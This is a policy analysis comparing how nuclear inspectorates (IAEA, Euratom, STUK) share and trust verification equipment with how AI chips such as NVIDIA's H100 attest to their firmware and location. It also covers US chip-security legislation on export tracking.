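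JNFL finished explaining its design rules to the safety regulator on 8 June 2026, according to Kansai Electric Power's *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026), an update on the utility's plans for its spent fuel. But the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026), a record of a meeting on 7 September, shows that JNFL still had to amend its application for approval of the design and construction, and to settle how it would carry out test runs and inspections before completion. Another delay therefore seems likely.

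Even if JNFL meets the deadline, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) expects the plant to recover no plutonium in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. JNFL provisionally plans to process 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of the following fiscal year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026). That would yield about 600 kilograms of plutonium, or 75 significant quantities. Under the plan, the plant would process 400 tonnes a year, half its capacity, by fiscal 2030.

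Inspectors have used some of the equipment with real plutonium. Safeguards at the plant began on 31 March 2006, and during commissioning, staff put known amounts of plutonium into the glove boxes to calibrate the neutron detectors. Rokkasho therefore provides good evidence about designing, installing and calibrating shared equipment, but much less about running it. Nobody yet knows how many false alarms the monitoring software will raise in a normal year, whether inspectors can keep up with them, or how often a fault in a sealed instrument will hold up production. In 2009, Ehinger and Johnson called the project's success "anticipated", and the equipment has still not been tested in normal operation.

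Part of that test may begin before the plant is complete. Fukui Prefecture's progress chart of 28 July, *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), shows that JNFL now intends to start processing solutions and liquid waste before completion, although it still has to agree the timing with the regulator. The inspectors' tank sensors could then track real transfers before the shearing machine cuts any new fuel.

By the time Rokkasho begins commercial operation, more than twenty years will have passed since safeguards began there. Chew and colleagues warn that delays at J-MOX could leave equipment aged and software out of date before that factory opens, and Rokkasho has waited much longer. Replacing an old sensor or computer gives the IAEA a chance to add protection that the original designers left out. But the IAEA must approve and authenticate each shared replacement, so the parties may have to pay for some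 of that work twice before the plant produces anything commercially.

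## Euratom and the IAEA as two inspectorates sharing equipment

At Rokkasho, the IAEA's main partner is one country's safeguards authority. In the European Union, its partner is Euratom's inspectorate, which works in every member country and has been checking nuclear material there since before the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### An inspectorate that is also inspected

Euratom's inspectors work for the European Commission, the EU's executive, and have legal powers over companies. *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) applies to anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation, and Euratom can impose sanctions. The IAEA's rights come from agreements with governments, and it cannot itself penalize a company.

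The countries that set up Euratom are also the ones whose declarations the IAEA has to verify. The main text governing this verification is the *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands*, which Euratom and the IAEA also signed. Specialists call it INFCIRC/193, after its IAEA document number. It took effect in 1977 and now covers 26 countries, every EU member except France, which has a separate agreement.

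INFCIRC/193 gives Euratom two roles in inspections. Like a state authority, Euratom collects the operators' reports, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly list of changes. It can object to an individual IAEA inspector, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. But Euratom also carries out inspections, and the IAEA must take account of how effective they are.

Euratom arguably deserves more trust than a national authority. A government that wanted to hide a diversion would have to deceive or corrupt officials who work for all the member states, and its neighbours would have strong reasons to want it exposed. This protects against one dishonest member, but it would not reassure countries outside Europe that suspected the members of covering for one another, and the IAEA answers to those countries too.

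### Two people for every job

Under INFCIRC/193, the IAEA verifies the "findings of the Community's system of safeguards", and its work must include independent measurements and observations. The agreement's protocol limits that independence. Inspectors from both organizations were to arrive at the same time, and IAEA inspectors were to work by observing Euratom inspectors whenever that would achieve the IAEA's purpose. IAEA inspectors could do other work only if the two sides had specified it in advance, or if an unforeseen need was essential and urgent.

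This "observation regime" had the same weakness as inspection at West Valley, where inspectors who only watched a measurement still depended on the instrument. The protocol partly addressed this by having both organizations agree beforehand on how to choose random samples and check reference standards. But to decide which inspections to attend, the IAEA relied on a list of items from Euratom, which got its information from the operator.

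At other plants the two inspectorates worked in joint teams. Both arrangements took a lot of staff time, which is counted in person-days, each being one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours. *Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by IAEA officials Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that a uranium fuel factory under the observation regime took 450 IAEA person-days a year, more than one inspector for every day of the year. Two factories making mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which contains plutonium, had joint teams and took about 650 and 400.

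The laboratories were also doing similar work. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples in Euratom countries. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that Euratom took at least as many, and they think half the total would have been enough. That is probably right if each laboratory analysed its own samples and filed the results without comparing them. If the inspectorates did compare results, the second set could have exposed an error in the first, and dropping it would have saved work but removed a check.

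### The New Partnership Approach

On 28 April 1992 the IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, and Euratom's Commissioner, Cardoso e Cunha, signed an agreement in Brussels to replace both arrangements. They called it the New Partnership Approach. The inspectorates would plan inspections together, use the same procedures and instruments, share laboratories, cooperate on research and training, and replace inspectors with equipment where possible.

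The best-known principle was "one job, one person", which meant that one inspector from either organization would do any task that needed only one. Joint teams had often worked this way already, and the agreement made it official. "Quality control measures" were supposed to let each inspectorate still reach its own conclusions.

For a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, the inspectorates agreed on a full inventory check once a year, three shorter visits at quarterly intervals, and any inspections needed to verify spent fuel shipments. One inspector from either inspectorate could make a quarterly visit alone. This applied only to reactors without MOX fuel, of which the agreement covered 40.

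### Who handles a shared camera

At those quarterly visits, a Euratom inspector could install or remove a sealed camera unit. With nobody from the IAEA present, an intact seal would not prove that the pictures were genuine evidence, because the camera could have spent three months pointing at a similar pool somewhere else. The units therefore had devices that indicated where they were installed and removed. In 1995 the inspectorates were still developing a tamper-indicating device for one of the camera systems.

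Staff from both organizations reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg, where Euratom's inspectorate has its offices, so the IAEA did not have to rely on a Euratom summary of the recordings. But if the reviewers worked side by side and discussed each picture, the two reviews were not fully independent. It would have helped if each side had written down its findings before discussing them.

Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not say whose seals closed the units or who held any cryptographic keys. Finch and colleagues include Euratom among the partners that need a joint-use arrangement for equipment shared today. The usual restrictions should therefore apply, and Euratom could open a sealed camera only with an IAEA inspector present.

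Public-key signatures would let both inspectorates check pictures from surveillance cameras without letting either forge them, as with remotely monitored seals. Finch and colleagues list the IAEA's camera system, the Next Generation Surveillance System, among the devices that work with a data-collection standard based on public-key cryptography.

If Euratom set up a camera alone, the IAEA would have to trust Euratom to pass on the camera's correct public key. The two inspectorates could avoid this by both having staff present when the camera created its keys.

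The two inspectorates use different versions of a seal designed by the Joint Research Centre. Gonçalves, Abousahl and colleagues (2014), in *The European Commission Cooperative Support Programme*, describe a bolt with a unique internal pattern that inspectors read with ultrasound. Removing the bolt breaks a metal link inside it. About 900 were installed worldwide in the years before 2014, including in Canada and Pakistan. A newer version adds an optical fibre for continuous monitoring.

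The Joint Research Centre and Euratom's inspectorate both belong to the European Commission. When the IAEA uses one of these bolts in Romania or Lithuania, it therefore relies on a seal designed by the institution whose findings it verifies. The design passed a vulnerability assessment before the IAEA approved it, which is the right precaution. The IAEA would also want to read each bolt's pattern itself when an inspector fits the bolt, because later readings are useful only if the reference pattern is correct.

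### Where the savings came from

IAEA effort in the countries covered by INFCIRC/193 fell from about 3,000 person-days a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Thorstensen and Chitumbo attribute the fall to the New Partnership Approach and the closure of two large plants. They do not say how much each contributed, but they give figures for three factories.

| Factory | IAEA person-days a year before | After |
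|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel, Germany | 450 | 65 |
| MOX fuel, not fully operating afterwards | 650 | 330 |
| MOX fuel | 410 | 290 |

These reductions add up to 825 person-days, or 46 per cent of the total fall of 1,800. The other 975 must have come from the two closures and smaller savings elsewhere. The 825 may overstate what the partnership achieved, since a partly operating factory needs less inspection anyway.

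Much of the saving also had little to do with sharing equipment. At the German factory, the main changes were to make only the visits that the IAEA's own criteria required and to send one inspector to each interim visit. The IAEA could have made the first change without sharing any equipment. Shared equipment mattered more at the second MOX factory, where the IAEA expected unattended systems to reduce the total further, to 150 person-days. Inspectors had been there continuously and would then need to come for only four or five days a month.

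All these figures count only the IAEA's staff, so a job that moves from an IAEA inspector to a Euratom inspector counts as a saving even though someone still has to do it. At Georges Besse II, for instance, the IAEA later cut its effort by 60 per cent while Euratom's stayed the same.

### Partnership or delegation

In June 1992 Blix told the IAEA's Board of Governors that member states would accept a genuine partnership, but not one "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks to our partners". He wanted the IAEA to have access to all the information it needed, draw its own conclusions and meet its own goals.

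Thorstensen and Chitumbo argue that the partnership passes this test because the IAEA still performs every activity its criteria require. That is hard to reconcile with "one job, one person". If a Euratom inspector makes a quarterly visit alone, the IAEA has not performed that visit in any ordinary sense. Their argument is stronger for the cameras, whose recordings the IAEA can examine itself, than for a measurement that leaves only a number in a Euratom inspector's notes.

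Quality control could close that gap, depending on how the inspectorates do it. Suppose a Euratom inspector measures 60 items and records three false results. If the IAEA then picks six of the 60 at random and measures them again, the chance that it misses all three false results is

(54 × 53 × 52) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 72 per cent

With 20 repeat measurements the chance falls to 29 per cent. So a few repeat measurements would catch a careless inspector, who makes many mistakes, much more reliably than a dishonest one who falsifies a few results. The IAEA would also have to choose the items to remeasure after Euratom had recorded its results. If quality control meant only checking that the paperwork was complete and the instrument calibrated, it would give no protection against deliberate falsification.

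Thorstensen and Chitumbo do not describe the quality control measures or say how often the IAEA repeated a Euratom measurement and what it found. Their figures are good evidence that the partnership reduced the IAEA's effort, but do not establish that the IAEA's conclusions remained independent. Thorstensen and Chitumbo were also defending an arrangement they helped to run.

Finch and colleagues, at Sandia in the United States, also list "doubts about the independence of IAEA's safeguards conclusions" among the possible disadvantages of sharing equipment, though they do not single out Euratom.

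Another difficulty is fairness to countries outside Euratom. Thorstensen and Chitumbo thought the IAEA could extend parts of the partnership to other regions with the necessary technical capabilities. They cited Euratom's more than 30 years of experience, its laboratories and its range of inspection work as grounds for their confidence in it. These are reasons to think that Euratom can do the job well, but they are little evidence that it would report a finding that embarrassed its members. A government in another region could fairly ask why the IAEA should assume that it would.

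The European Commission (2025) says that a 2022 evaluation found the previous safeguards regulation, from 2005, had been implemented successfully but had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed. That evaluation covered the rules for operators. Even a very good result would have shown only that Euratom's inspectorate was effective, not whether the IAEA could have caught it in an error.

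### Errors that both inspectorates would share

Deliberate falsification by Euratom seems unlikely, and shared mistakes are probably the more realistic worry. When inspectors jointly verify the inventory at European uranium fuel factories, they use a Joint Research Centre method called COMPUCEA, which measures uranium content with X-rays and enrichment with gamma rays. Gonçalves and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the IAEA was developing new software for COMPUCEA, which Commission staff would validate, intended to replace the existing software in both organizations' instruments. Validation by the partner is a useful check on the programmers, but if both missed an error, each inspectorate would confirm the other's wrong result.

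The centre also makes certified reference materials, which laboratories use to calibrate their instruments, and it analyses samples for both inspectorates. If a reference material had a certified enrichment of 4.00 per cent but a true enrichment of 4.04 per cent, every instrument calibrated with it would read about 1 per cent low. The two inspectorates' results would still agree, because both would contain the same error.

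Comparisons between laboratories offer some protection against errors in the Joint Research Centre's certified values. The centre sends out samples, and each laboratory reports its results with their uncertainties. If a certified value were wrong, laboratories that had calibrated their instruments with other materials would all differ from it in the same direction. The comparison would not reveal the error if every laboratory calibrated with materials from the same source, so the IAEA has reason to keep at least one measurement chain that does not depend on the centre.

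### The 2025 regulation

The new Euratom regulation took effect in July 2025. It leaves INFCIRC/193 in place and mainly changes what operators have to tell Euratom. Operators must send their reports electronically, and the requirements vary more with how useful the material would be for weapons. According to the preamble, it is essential to consider safeguards early in the design of a new plant. The builders of Rokkasho had too little guidance from the IAEA at that stage.

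There are new questionnaires for plants that pack spent fuel into canisters and for repositories that bury it. They apply from 16 December 2025, according to VATESI, Lithuania's nuclear regulator. The old accounting report forms remain in use until October 2028.

Better declarations will help both inspectorates, because Euratom passes much of the information on to the IAEA. But this also means that both start from the same information. If an operator misdescribes a plant in its questionnaire and nobody notices during the joint check of the design, the inspectorates may put their shared cameras in the wrong places.

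### Measuring fuel before burial in Finland

Finland will be the first country to use an encapsulation plant and repository of this kind. The company Posiva built them at Olkiluoto, on the west coast, and will bury the fuel about 430 metres underground. The IAEA, Euratom and STUK, Finland's radiation and nuclear safety authority, will all rely on the same measurements.

Euratom and the IAEA plan to measure every spent fuel assembly, because nobody will be able to measure it again once the canister is welded and buried. They will use one set of instruments and share the results, according to *NDA Verification of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal* by Tupasela, Honkamaa and colleagues. *Non-Destructive Assay of Spent Nuclear Fuel Prior to Geological Disposal in Finland* (Rimppi, Honkamaa and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two main instruments work. Both stand underwater in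 the storage pool, one on top of the other, and measure an assembly at the same time.

One instrument is a ring with 182 gamma-ray detectors that turn through a full circle around the assembly. A computer reconstructs a cross-section from the readings, which shows inspectors whether a single fuel rod is missing. The other instrument counts neutrons to check whether the fuel still contains fissile material. Some neutrons leave the assembly, slow down in the surrounding water and plastic, and return to cause more fissions. A cadmium shield slid around the assembly absorbs most of these slow neutrons, so the count falls if fissile material is present. For most of the Finnish fuel, the ratio of the count without the shield to the count with it is between 1.03 and 1.05. In theory, the ratio would be 0.97 for fuel in which neutrons caused no further fissions.

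Practical pressures at a measurement site can affect inspectors' judgement. In *Safeguards Verification Concept for Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Honkamaa, Moring and colleagues (2021) considered measuring the fuel inside the encapsulation plant, just before workers put it in a canister. But the plant has nowhere to set aside a single assembly, so an inconclusive result would hold up production and put inspectors under pressure to reach a clear one. The inspectorates decided instead to measure at the storage pool and use cameras and seals to maintain continuity of knowledge during the short journey to the plant. If continuity is lost, they can measure the assemblies again there.

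Even at the pool, the instruments have to be reliable. A transport cask will usually carry 36 assemblies, and inspectors must clear all of them before workers close the lid. If 97 per cent of first measurements succeed and failures are independent, the chance that all 36 succeed is 0.97³⁶, or 33 per cent. If 99 per cent succeed, the chance rises to 70 per cent. Posiva plans to fill up to 60 canisters a year, and a canister for this type of fuel holds 12 assemblies, so even with a 99 per cent success rate, inspectors would have to repeat about seven measurements a year.

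In 2021 the parties had not settled who would own the instruments. The IAEA and the Commission had bought a pool of the gamma-ray devices from an industrial supplier, but STUK, the authority of the state under inspection, had developed the neutron instrument. Outsiders should therefore carry out that instrument's vulnerability assessment.

As in Rokkasho's shared laboratory, the two inspectorates' conclusions would not be fully independent if they came from the same readings. Honkamaa and colleagues suggest developing several programs to analyse the gamma-ray data in parallel. This would cheaply restore some independence because different programs are less likely to share an error, but none could correct false data from the detectors. For a stronger check, the IAEA could occasionally bring its own instrument and measure a few assemblies that it chose after seeing the shared results.

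Finland avoided some of the retrofitting that Rokkasho needed because the inspectorates started early. The IAEA set up a project for the two facilities in 2012 and worked with Euratom, STUK and the operator, Posiva, while Posiva was still designing and building them. Lam Redondo's *Verifying Spent Nuclear Fuel in Deep Geological Repositories* quotes a STUK official who says this reduced the need for later changes and saved resources for everyone. That is plausible, but nobody has published a comparison of costs with Rokkasho.

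By October 2025, teams had measured 155 assemblies in trials at Finland's two nuclear power plants. In slides for a talk that month, Rimppi (2025) described the measurement methods as ready and most of the safeguards equipment as installed. Finland's government granted Posiva an operating licence a year later, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva cannot start until STUK completes a final inspection, and it has given no date. The shared system has worked in trials but has not yet been used to clear a cask for disposal.

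Burial is due to continue into the 2120s, so people who never saw the fuel will need to be able to trust the records. Honkamaa and colleagues would let each of the three inspectorates keep its own archive, and say that if they combine them, all three must be able to trust that nobody changes the data. Separate archives seem safer, because a measurement altered in one would conflict with the other two, and a future inspector could find the discrepancy without deciding in advance which archive to trust.

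## How an AI chip produces evidence about itself

A regulator who accepts attestations from a data centre has less say over the chips that produce them than Euratom and the IAEA have over the instruments in Finland, because the chipmaker has already designed the chips.

### From a key to a signed report

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, publishes much of the procedure its chips use to produce evidence about themselves. Its H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computing. The H100 is from NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which newer designs have followed. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, manufactures the chip to NVIDIA's design.

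During manufacture, each H100 receives its own private key, which is stored in fuses on the chip. NVIDIA then issues a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate, called an endorsement, is NVIDIA's signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.

When the chip starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash of the code before running it. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes this step for BlueField-3, a network chip used in data centres. According to the document, one certificate in the chip's certificate chain contains a hash of the hardware configuration and of the first firmware that anyone can change, and the next contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The measuring has to begin with code that nobody can change, because altered code could report a false hash for whatever it loads next.

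A developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes how to get a report from a Hopper GPU. The person requesting the report generates a nonce, a random number used only once. Software on the server passes the request to the driver, the program that controls the GPU, and the driver passes it to a small processor on the GPU. That processor returns the measurements with a signature. The requester then fetches the chip's certificate, confirms that it is valid and has not been revoked, checks the signature, and compares the measurements with reference values.

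The nonce serves the same purpose as the counter in a remotely monitored seal. If the signed report contains a different nonce from the one sent, the report may be old. The regulator must choose the nonce, or the operator could reuse an old report. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users who see a mismatch to try again and to report the problem to NVIDIA if it persists. That is sensible advice for a customer, who has probably encountered a software fault, but a regulator would also have to consider deception.

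NVIDIA also publishes the reference values, in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. A wiki page of the IETF, an internet standards body, shows some of the entries, including version 535.104.05 of the driver for the GH100 (the silicon inside the H100) and firmware for network cards and switches. A match with these values is good evidence that the chip loaded the release NVIDIA published, but the release itself could still contain a flaw, just as a circuit board can match a faulty drawing.

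A regulator would also need to know exactly what each value covers. The developer who wrote the forum post described the procedure step by step but still had to ask what the driver measurements covered.

### One company at most of the links

Users can run NVIDIA's software on their own computers to compare the values, or send the report to NVIDIA's online verification service. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results, which include whether a certificate is good, revoked or of unknown status, and whether the software could read the reference values.

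Another company's verification service may still rely on the chip's maker to check the evidence. Intel's Trust Authority, for example, checks evidence from Intel's own processors but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel's service returns no result at all.

A regulator that runs the check on its own computer no longer has to trust NVIDIA's verdict on each report. It still needs NVIDIA's root certificate, which is the basis for trusting the endorsements. The troubleshooting guide suggests that users who are missing this file reinstall NVIDIA's software, so the certificate evidently comes with the program. The regulator should get the certificate, like a seal's public key, through a channel that the operator cannot interfere with.

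| Link | Who controls it | What a falsehood there would make the regulator believe |
|---|---|---|
| Private key | The chipmaker designs its storage, and the foundry makes the chip | That a genuine chip answered, when someone with a copied key did |
| Certificate | Chipmaker | That a counterfeit chip is genuine |
| Start-up measurement | The chipmaker designs it, and the foundry builds it | That altered firmware is the approved release |
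| Delivery of the challenge and the report | Data-centre operator | That the chips that answered are the only ones on the site |
| Reference values | Chipmaker | That firmware with a hidden function is ordinary firmware |
| Checking service | Chipmaker, unless the regulator runs its own | That a report passed when it failed |
| Nonce and list of expected chips | Regulator | That an old report is new, or that nobody is missing from the list |

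The operator would struggle to forge a report but can easily withhold one. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 GPUs and the operator submits reports from only 6,000. Every signature will be valid, and the regulator will need another source, such as sales records, to learn about the other 4,000.

The chipmaker could deceive a regulator much more thoroughly, but it has a strong commercial reason not to. Its customers use attestation to decide whether to trust rented chips with valuable data, and they would leave if they found the attestations were false. This reason is less reassuring when the regulator is checking whether the chipmaker itself has broken the rules, for example by selling to a forbidden buyer.

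In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine attestation on commercial hardware. Intel and AMD, whose processors were affected, replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. This limit is reasonable for most customers, who rent chips in a guarded building and worry mainly about hackers and other tenants. It is a problem for a regulator, because the people with physical access work for the party under inspection.

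### What a valid report leaves out

An H100 can report its identity, its firmware and its security mode, including whether it is protecting data from the rest of the server. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists other facts that governments and auditors might want to know: how much computing a developer used, how the chips were connected, where they are, and what data and training techniques went into a model.

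The gap is easiest to see with the amount of computing. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and might sustain 40 per cent of that in training. Reaching the threshold would take

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would get there in 29 days. If a regulator collected an attestation from every chip on the first day and again on the last, the two sets could look the same whether the cluster had trained one enormous model, served thousands of small customers or stood idle.

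The security mode can make the workload harder to see. NVIDIA designed it to hide a customer's data from the company that runs the servers, and it also hides the data from other observers.

### Locating a chip by the speed of its replies

Location is the missing fact that software can most nearly supply. The usual proposal relies on the time a message takes to travel. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a nonce, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after t milliseconds cannot have come from further away than

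distance = 200 × t / 2 kilometres

If a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of it. Hainan, China's southern island province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip is not there. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit only to 1,500 kilometres.

Busy networks and indirect cable routes can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. Ordinary faults therefore cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. However, the method depends on the key staying inside the chip, because someone who had copied the key could answer from a computer near the landmark while the chip was in another country.

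Location estimates are also imprecise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That requires timing the signal's round trip to about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not always from Malaysia, which is across a narrow strait.

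The idea is a few years old. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, found that a version needing only new software seemed feasible and fairly cheap. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a legal requirement, points to working prototypes on H100s. Alphabet reportedly already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres in a similar way to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Alphabet's task is easier because it owns the chips and the buildings and has no reason to deceive itself.

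People have disputed whether chipmakers could do this for customers' chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who sponsors the legislation, remembers NVIDIA's technical staff responding "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his account, adding that nothing was in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request for comment. A sponsor's recollection is weak evidence, but NVIDIA's conduct has since supported it.

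In December 2025 NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, free software that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (companies that buy GPUs and rent out the computing) outside the United States. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system uses data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. For comparison, O'Gara and colleagues mention more than 100,000 H100s as the sort of number a single leading developer uses.

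Attestation also gives NVIDIA some information about a chip's location. NVIDIA tells users of its verification service that it collects their IP addresses along with each GPU's unique identity. An IP address is weak evidence of location because the operator controls how its traffic reaches the internet, but if a chip's verification requests suddenly began coming from an IP address in a new country, it would be worth asking why.

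CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, gives the most careful assessment. It rates several methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and prefers timed messages backed by physical inspections to inventory software, video inspections or having owners mail chips in. CSET expects the method to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a price that is "feasible but non-trivial", but warns that its shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. To avoid a conflict of interest, CSET would have a certified third party run the landmarks and the reporting servers. Fleet Intelligence does not meet that standard, because NVIDIA makes its money by selling the chips it would be tracking.

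Even a perfect location fix would not show who is using a chip or for what. An article in Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article also calls tracking at scale infeasible, which looks too strong after NVIDIA's announcement, but its point about use still holds.

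### Functions that chips do not have yet

Chips would need new functions to report on their workloads. O'Gara and colleagues collected proposals at a workshop in August 2024. A secure meter inside the chip could count its operations, and a counter that only goes up would stop anyone from lowering the total. Encrypted links between chips could show which ones were working together, or limit how many could do so. Under "offline licensing", a chip would run only while it held a valid licence.

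A regulator would learn much more from these functions, and some would also let somebody switch off a customer's computers. O'Gara and colleagues argue that companies might accept them in exchange for looser export controls, because a government that could see how chips were being used would have less reason to ban their sale. They concede that this might require extremely high confidence.

The proposals were still mostly at the research stage when Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reviewed them in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, think functions built into chips could eventually have the smallest margin of error of any technical method. Some of the foundations for these functions, such as secure start-up, are already common because customers want them for cybersecurity.

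Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the "severe security challenges". A state that suspected the chipmaker or the foundry would want proof that the finished silicon matched its published design. They treat comparing a scanned chip with its design files as an open research problem, along with using trusted system software to work out what program a chip has really run if the operator has disguised it. They expect cheats to be able to get around such checks until research makes substantial progress. Chips already in data centres may need replacing, unless regulators use separate monitoring devices.

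The other large gap is that commercial attestation is not designed to resist physical attack by well-resourced attackers. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that holds up against such attackers, potentially including states, and the IAEA assumes a similar adversary.

### The law in the United States

Members of both parties introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). In June 2026, Representative Huizenga offered a version of the Act as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Huizenga, 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

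Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every exported AI data-centre chip the text covers. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a forbidden destination.

A company could comply without using a chip's signature. The permitted mechanisms include on-site audits, timed messages through a trusted landmark, and periodic "attestations" by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. "Attestation" here has its ordinary legal meaning of a formal statement, which a nuclear inspector would call a declaration and would need to verify.

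Foster had earlier told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but Huizenga's text would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside a permitted area, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The first location checks would therefore probably rely on the keys and firmware that chips already have. The requirements would not apply to chips in the United States, so a regulator there would gain no new evidence about domestic data centres.

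Commerce could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require designers, sellers and distributors to provide the information for it. For exports, this record would supply the list of expected chips that attestation lacks. Commerce could also give companies a reasonable time to repair a mechanism that failed to confirm a chip was still in a permitted place, and then require them to report the failure. A failed check, like a broken IAEA seal, would be a reason to investigate.

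The security testing comes late. Commerce would first recommend effective and feasible mechanisms, within 210 days, but the text does not call for an estimate of what it would cost to defeat them on a large scale until two years after enactment, a year after the first requirement is due. The IAEA wants its vulnerability assessment before it authorizes an instrument. Staffing may be tight as well. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would need ten more employees and cost the government $12 million through 2031. It lists their work as writing regulations, processing licences, finding unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but does not mention testing the mechanisms.

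The Act was close to passing in early December 2026. *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that the Senate had attached it to its version of the defence bill by August. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The final text was not yet public, so its details could still differ from Huizenga's version.

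Since 19 November 2026, overseas data centres have needed a US licence to supply computing power above a set limit to companies with headquarters in China, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. The limit is 12 million points of processing performance, which would be roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 points each on the scale that Commerce normally uses. Applying the rule requires knowing which tenant is using the chips, and neither an attestation nor a timed reply shows that. NVIDIA now reportedly asks neoclouds for lists of their customers before it allocates any GPUs, so the evidence of who uses the chips is still the operator's own declaration.

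## Applying the inspectors' methods to chip evidence

Suppose a data centre is allowed to run existing AI models for customers but not to train large new ones. The operator declares that the site holds 10,000 AI chips, also called accelerators, all running approved firmware. Because of the limit on training, the regulator asks for and receives a signed report from each chip. The signatures and the chipmaker's certificates are valid, and the firmware measurements match the chipmaker's reference values. Nuclear inspectors would want to know much more before relying on these reports, starting with who might be trying to deceive them.

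### Whose side the chipmaker is on

The IAEA assumes that the operator it inspects is backed by a state. That assumption doesn't fit a chipmaker well, because a chipmaker is usually a supplier, like the company that sold a plant its scales. If an American regulator is checking an American data centre, the chipmaker has little to gain from forging reports for one customer. It has more to gain from forging them if honest reports would show that its chips had reached a forbidden buyer. If Chinese inspectors were checking the same site under a treaty, they would have to assume that the US government could order an American chipmaker to help deceive them, so they should give the same 10,000 reports much less weight.

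A regulator that did not trust the chip's designer would have to doubt the keys, the firmware and the reference values. Baker and colleagues add that the designer might have misstated the chip's performance, which would distort any estimate of the site's computing capacity.

A change to the silicon would be hard to keep secret. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because several layers of staff have to approve it. Signing a false certificate or an altered firmware release would probably involve far fewer people, so a suspicious regulator should worry about those first.

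### What the nuclear rules would require

The IAEA would want experts to try to defeat the chip's reporting functions before it accepted the functions' output. Security specialists told Baker and colleagues that hardware companies rarely hire leading research laboratories to attack their products. Intel reported that its own staff found all 21 hardware vulnerabilities it discovered in 2024. NVIDIA said at the time that it had no bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to report flaws.

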